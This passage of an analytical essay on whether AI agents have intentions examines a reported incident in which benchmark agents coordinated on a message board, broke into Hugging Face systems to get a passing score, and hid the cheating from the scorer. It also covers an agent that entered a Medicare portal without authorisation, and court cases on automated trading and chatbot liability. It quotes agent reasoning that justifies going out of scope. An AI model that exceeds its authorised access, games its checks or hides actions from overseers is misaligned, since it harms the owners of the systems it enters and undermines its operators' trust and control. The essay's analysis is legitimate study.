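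In a comparison made after the incident, OpenAI found that models taking ExploitGym could be more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when they had the instructions and surrounding software that customers use. The comparison doesn't show whether the instructions gave the models a reason to stay within their limits or suppressed a habit that had no reason behind it.

Another problem is that Wijk and colleagues left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, because most of the 1,300 or so transcripts were so long. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A model that reads this way may attribute sensible motives to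 an agent when the record contains only a string of attempts, much as people attributed motives to Heider and Simmel's triangles.

An interpretivist can therefore reasonably say, based on the record, that the agents wanted to get past the scorer. For a realist, a claim about motive is a hypothesis about what was going on inside the agents, and the record is consistent with that hypothesis but doesn't confirm it.

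### What the agents knew

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may well be right about the agent's aim, but the transcripts make the claim about its knowledge harder to believe. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

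Scruples rarely changed what the agents did. One agent, however, decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A third objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the agent that had asked dropped the idea. Wijk and colleagues claim that agents often recognised the activity as unintended, but they base this on an automated scan of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they can't say how many did.

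If the written reasoning is a fair guide, the agents resemble the man who keeps pumping poisoned water for his pay. If he poisons the household intentionally, the agents could have broken into Hugging Face intentionally without aiming to harm it.

### Means or ends

The break-in seems to involve more than independence of means, because the agents appear to have replaced the end OpenAI gave them with a passing score. OpenAI asked them to pass a test and specified the means, but they chose their own. The specified means make this case less ambiguous than the edited test. An agent that produced the flag by cheating hadn't done what OpenAI asked, and the agents evidently understood this, because they tried to hide their cheating from the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

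Even if the agents replaced the end in their instructions, they may not have chosen the new one. Training had rewarded passing scores, whether or not the agents earned them honestly, so they may have been pursuing the end that training gave them. If so, the break-in is still a case of independence of means.

Some agents acted in ways that did not help their own scores. The agents needed volunteers to test their ideas about the scorer, in experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own attempt. One agent with a very large budget of work left agreed to end its run early so that the others could learn something. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others left scripts that would report on the scorer after they had finished, when they could no longer benefit.

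This is the closest example in the record of independence of ends, but it also has more ordinary explanations. Many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag and so had little to lose. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents when they had a tool for it, and thinks this training carried over to the message board. The volunteers often acted on requests, sometimes under considerable pressure. An agent that adopts a goal because another agent asks it to is not choosing its own end, although no person gave it that end either.

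Bratman's theory describes the behaviour of one of these volunteers well. The volunteer promised to run a risky experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to honour its commitment. The volunteer wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to keep its word. Taken at face value, this is a commitment that held against a contrary desire. Keshet could answer that a model trained on human writing will produce sentences about keeping promises whether or not it can make one. Evidence that the promise changed what the agent did would help, but Wijk and colleagues aren't certain that it ran the experiment.

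### The Medicare portal

In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a system belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted him as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, the agent had entered a statistics portal without authorisation in June while researching public spending on health care. OpenAI said it had learned of this only in August, the access was unintentional, and its review had found no access to patient records.

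This is the clearer case of independence of means. Somebody wanted information about health spending, and the agent went to get it from a place it wasn't allowed to enter. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it had any other goal. They also don't include the agent's reasoning, and the result would have been the same whether it ignored the limit or never noticed it, so we can't tell which happened.

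Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported on emails and text messages that showed delays and worries in Canberra. The government has since accepted every recommendation of a rapid review it ordered after the incident. AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour by their models immediately, and a new regulator will be able to test models independently and impose penalties. The government will also consider reforming the criminal law, and plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. A duty to report misaligned behaviour can apply without anyone establishing what the agent intended.

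### How common such conduct is

*Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental* notes that the Australian government wants to stop companies from deciding for themselves whether to report what their agents do. While companies can decide, the number of known incidents depends on what they notice and choose to publish. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. To turn that count into a rate, we would need to know how many agents were running and what they were doing.

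Even for a single incident, the share of agents that took part depends on which agents we count. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of these joined it. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, the 700 that attacked would be 3.5% of the total. The higher figure covers agents that had already found the board, mostly because they had impossible tasks, while the lower one includes agents that never had a reason to look for it.

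The investigation couldn't fill this gap because its agreed terms excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. OpenAI has studied the training, but someone else needs to check a developer's account of its own incident.

### Quoine v B2C2

Courts have to decide who bears a loss even without a theory of machine intention. In the best-known case on the subject, *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020, programs much simpler than OpenAI's agents had traded with each other at about 250 times the market price.

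Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded there using a program written by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. He had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, to use when it couldn't get enough market data. In April 2017, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, Quoine made an error while changing its systems and cut off the prices its own trading program needed. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether on their behalf. B2C2's program sold it to them at about the fallback price, receiving about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

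Quoine argued that the trades had been a mistake. A court may set a contract aside if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew it, or in some circumstances should have known it. But no person on either side had known about the trades when they happened. The majority held that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's, from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. It found that Boonen had not known that anyone who accepted his fallback price would be making a mistake, and had not set the price to take advantage of that. It also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract.

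Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought it made little sense to search for knowledge in a programmer's mind when the programs were built to trade without people. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and their circumstances. In his view, any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so the court should have allowed Quoine to undo the trades.

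The majority treated B2C2's program much as Davidson treated the heat-seeking missile, by looking for the relevant mental state in the person who made it. It could do so because the program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. But the method works for B2C2's program because Boonen had imagined a situation and chosen a price for it. Determinism isn't enough, since a language model that always picks its most probable token is also deterministic, and nobody decided that it should edit a test. If we applied the method to the coding agent, we could ask only whether its developer knew that agents sometimes edit tests, which is a question about risk.

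Lord Mance's question applies unchanged to a coding agent, because it doesn't depend on what anybody actually had in mind. However, it concerns whether B2C2 could fairly keep the money, and he could answer it without deciding who, if anyone, had sold the ether intentionally.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Legislators have made it unnecessary in most cases to look for a human mind behind a contract. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Under section 14, programs that the Act calls "electronic agents" can form a contract with each other even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. If a user's software books a 6 a.m. flight with two connections, the user can't escape the contract merely because no person chose that flight.

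The drafters still kept a role for intention. Their official comment on the section says that "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". This resembles the accordion effect and has the same limit. It works as a rule for deciding who has to pay for the flight, but it doesn't explain the software's choice.

Contract law could function without actual intentions more easily than most areas of law because it had never relied on them much. Someone who signs a contract while privately intending not to keep it is still bound, since courts generally ask what a reasonable person would have understood by the signature. A statute that binds people to contracts they never saw extends this approach, but it provides little evidence about whether software acts.

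The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national laws. Under it, too, a contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed what an automated system did. The parties can agree on how to attribute the system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, so there is no need to establish what that person had in mind.

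Under the Model Law, one party can't rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party couldn't reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew this or could reasonably be expected to have known it. Quoine's customers could hardly have expected to buy ether at 250 times its price. But B2C2's program was trading by itself, so a court applying this rule would still have to decide what B2C2 should have known, and when. The Model Law may therefore require some human awareness to undo a contract, even though it requires none to make one.

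Outside the law of mistake, tribunals have attributed a program's words to a company with little difficulty. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a man that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after he had travelled. A British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected this. It held the airline liable because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, so liability didn't depend on anyone having intended the wrong answer.

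### Risky agents without intentions

Other parts of the law depend much more on what someone meant to do. The main US statute on breaking into computers, for example, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. According to OpenAI, nobody at the company intended to access Hugging Face's systems, but if employees had done what the agents did, they might have committed a crime.

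Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way that people do, so a law that requires intention could protect anyone who uses software to do harm. They propose objective standards instead. The law could ascribe an intention to a program based on what it does, or it could require the people who designed and used it to take reasonable care to reduce the risk. They compare these people to employers, who shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human worker with a program.

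Applied to the Hugging Face case, the proposal would lead a court to ask what OpenAI knew after the June alert and whether it took reasonable precautions before resuming the test. A large practical advantage is that the court could answer both questions from documents and testimony, without settling whether the agents had motives.

If the agents did have intentions, the proposal's title would be wrong, but most of the proposal would still hold, because employers are often liable for what their workers do intentionally. A more serious objection is that carelessness is a different wrong from hacking or fraud. If a court can find only that a company took too little care, it may have no way to recognize that anyone was cheated. Ascribing an intention to the program would let the court do so, but "intention" would then mean only that the program had behaved like someone who had one. A standard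 of reasonable care also doesn't cover harms that nobody could have foreseen, so the responsibility gap remains for those harms unless the law makes someone pay regardless of fault.

The comparison with employers raises a further difficulty, because employers aren't liable for everything their workers do. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus although his employer had forbidden it. The company was liable because he was still doing his job, though in a prohibited way. An employer may escape liability when a worker goes off on what an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". The difference between the two situations is close to the distinction between independence of means and independence of ends. The Medicare agent resembles the bus driver. An agent that gave up its test to help strangers on a message board is harder to classify,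 and a company might argue that it was on a frolic. Ayres and Balkin have good reason not to make liability depend on whether an agent was on a frolic, since that would reward companies for building agents that stray furthest from their tasks.

The frolic rule depends on what the worker was trying to do, so it follows the facts about action fairly closely. Most rules for software don't. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats a fixed script and a language model alike, although a person chose every step of the script but not every step the model takes. This suggests that its drafters wanted traders to be able to rely on automated contracts, and were not trying to establish who acts. Similarly, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even though it was the dog that bit.
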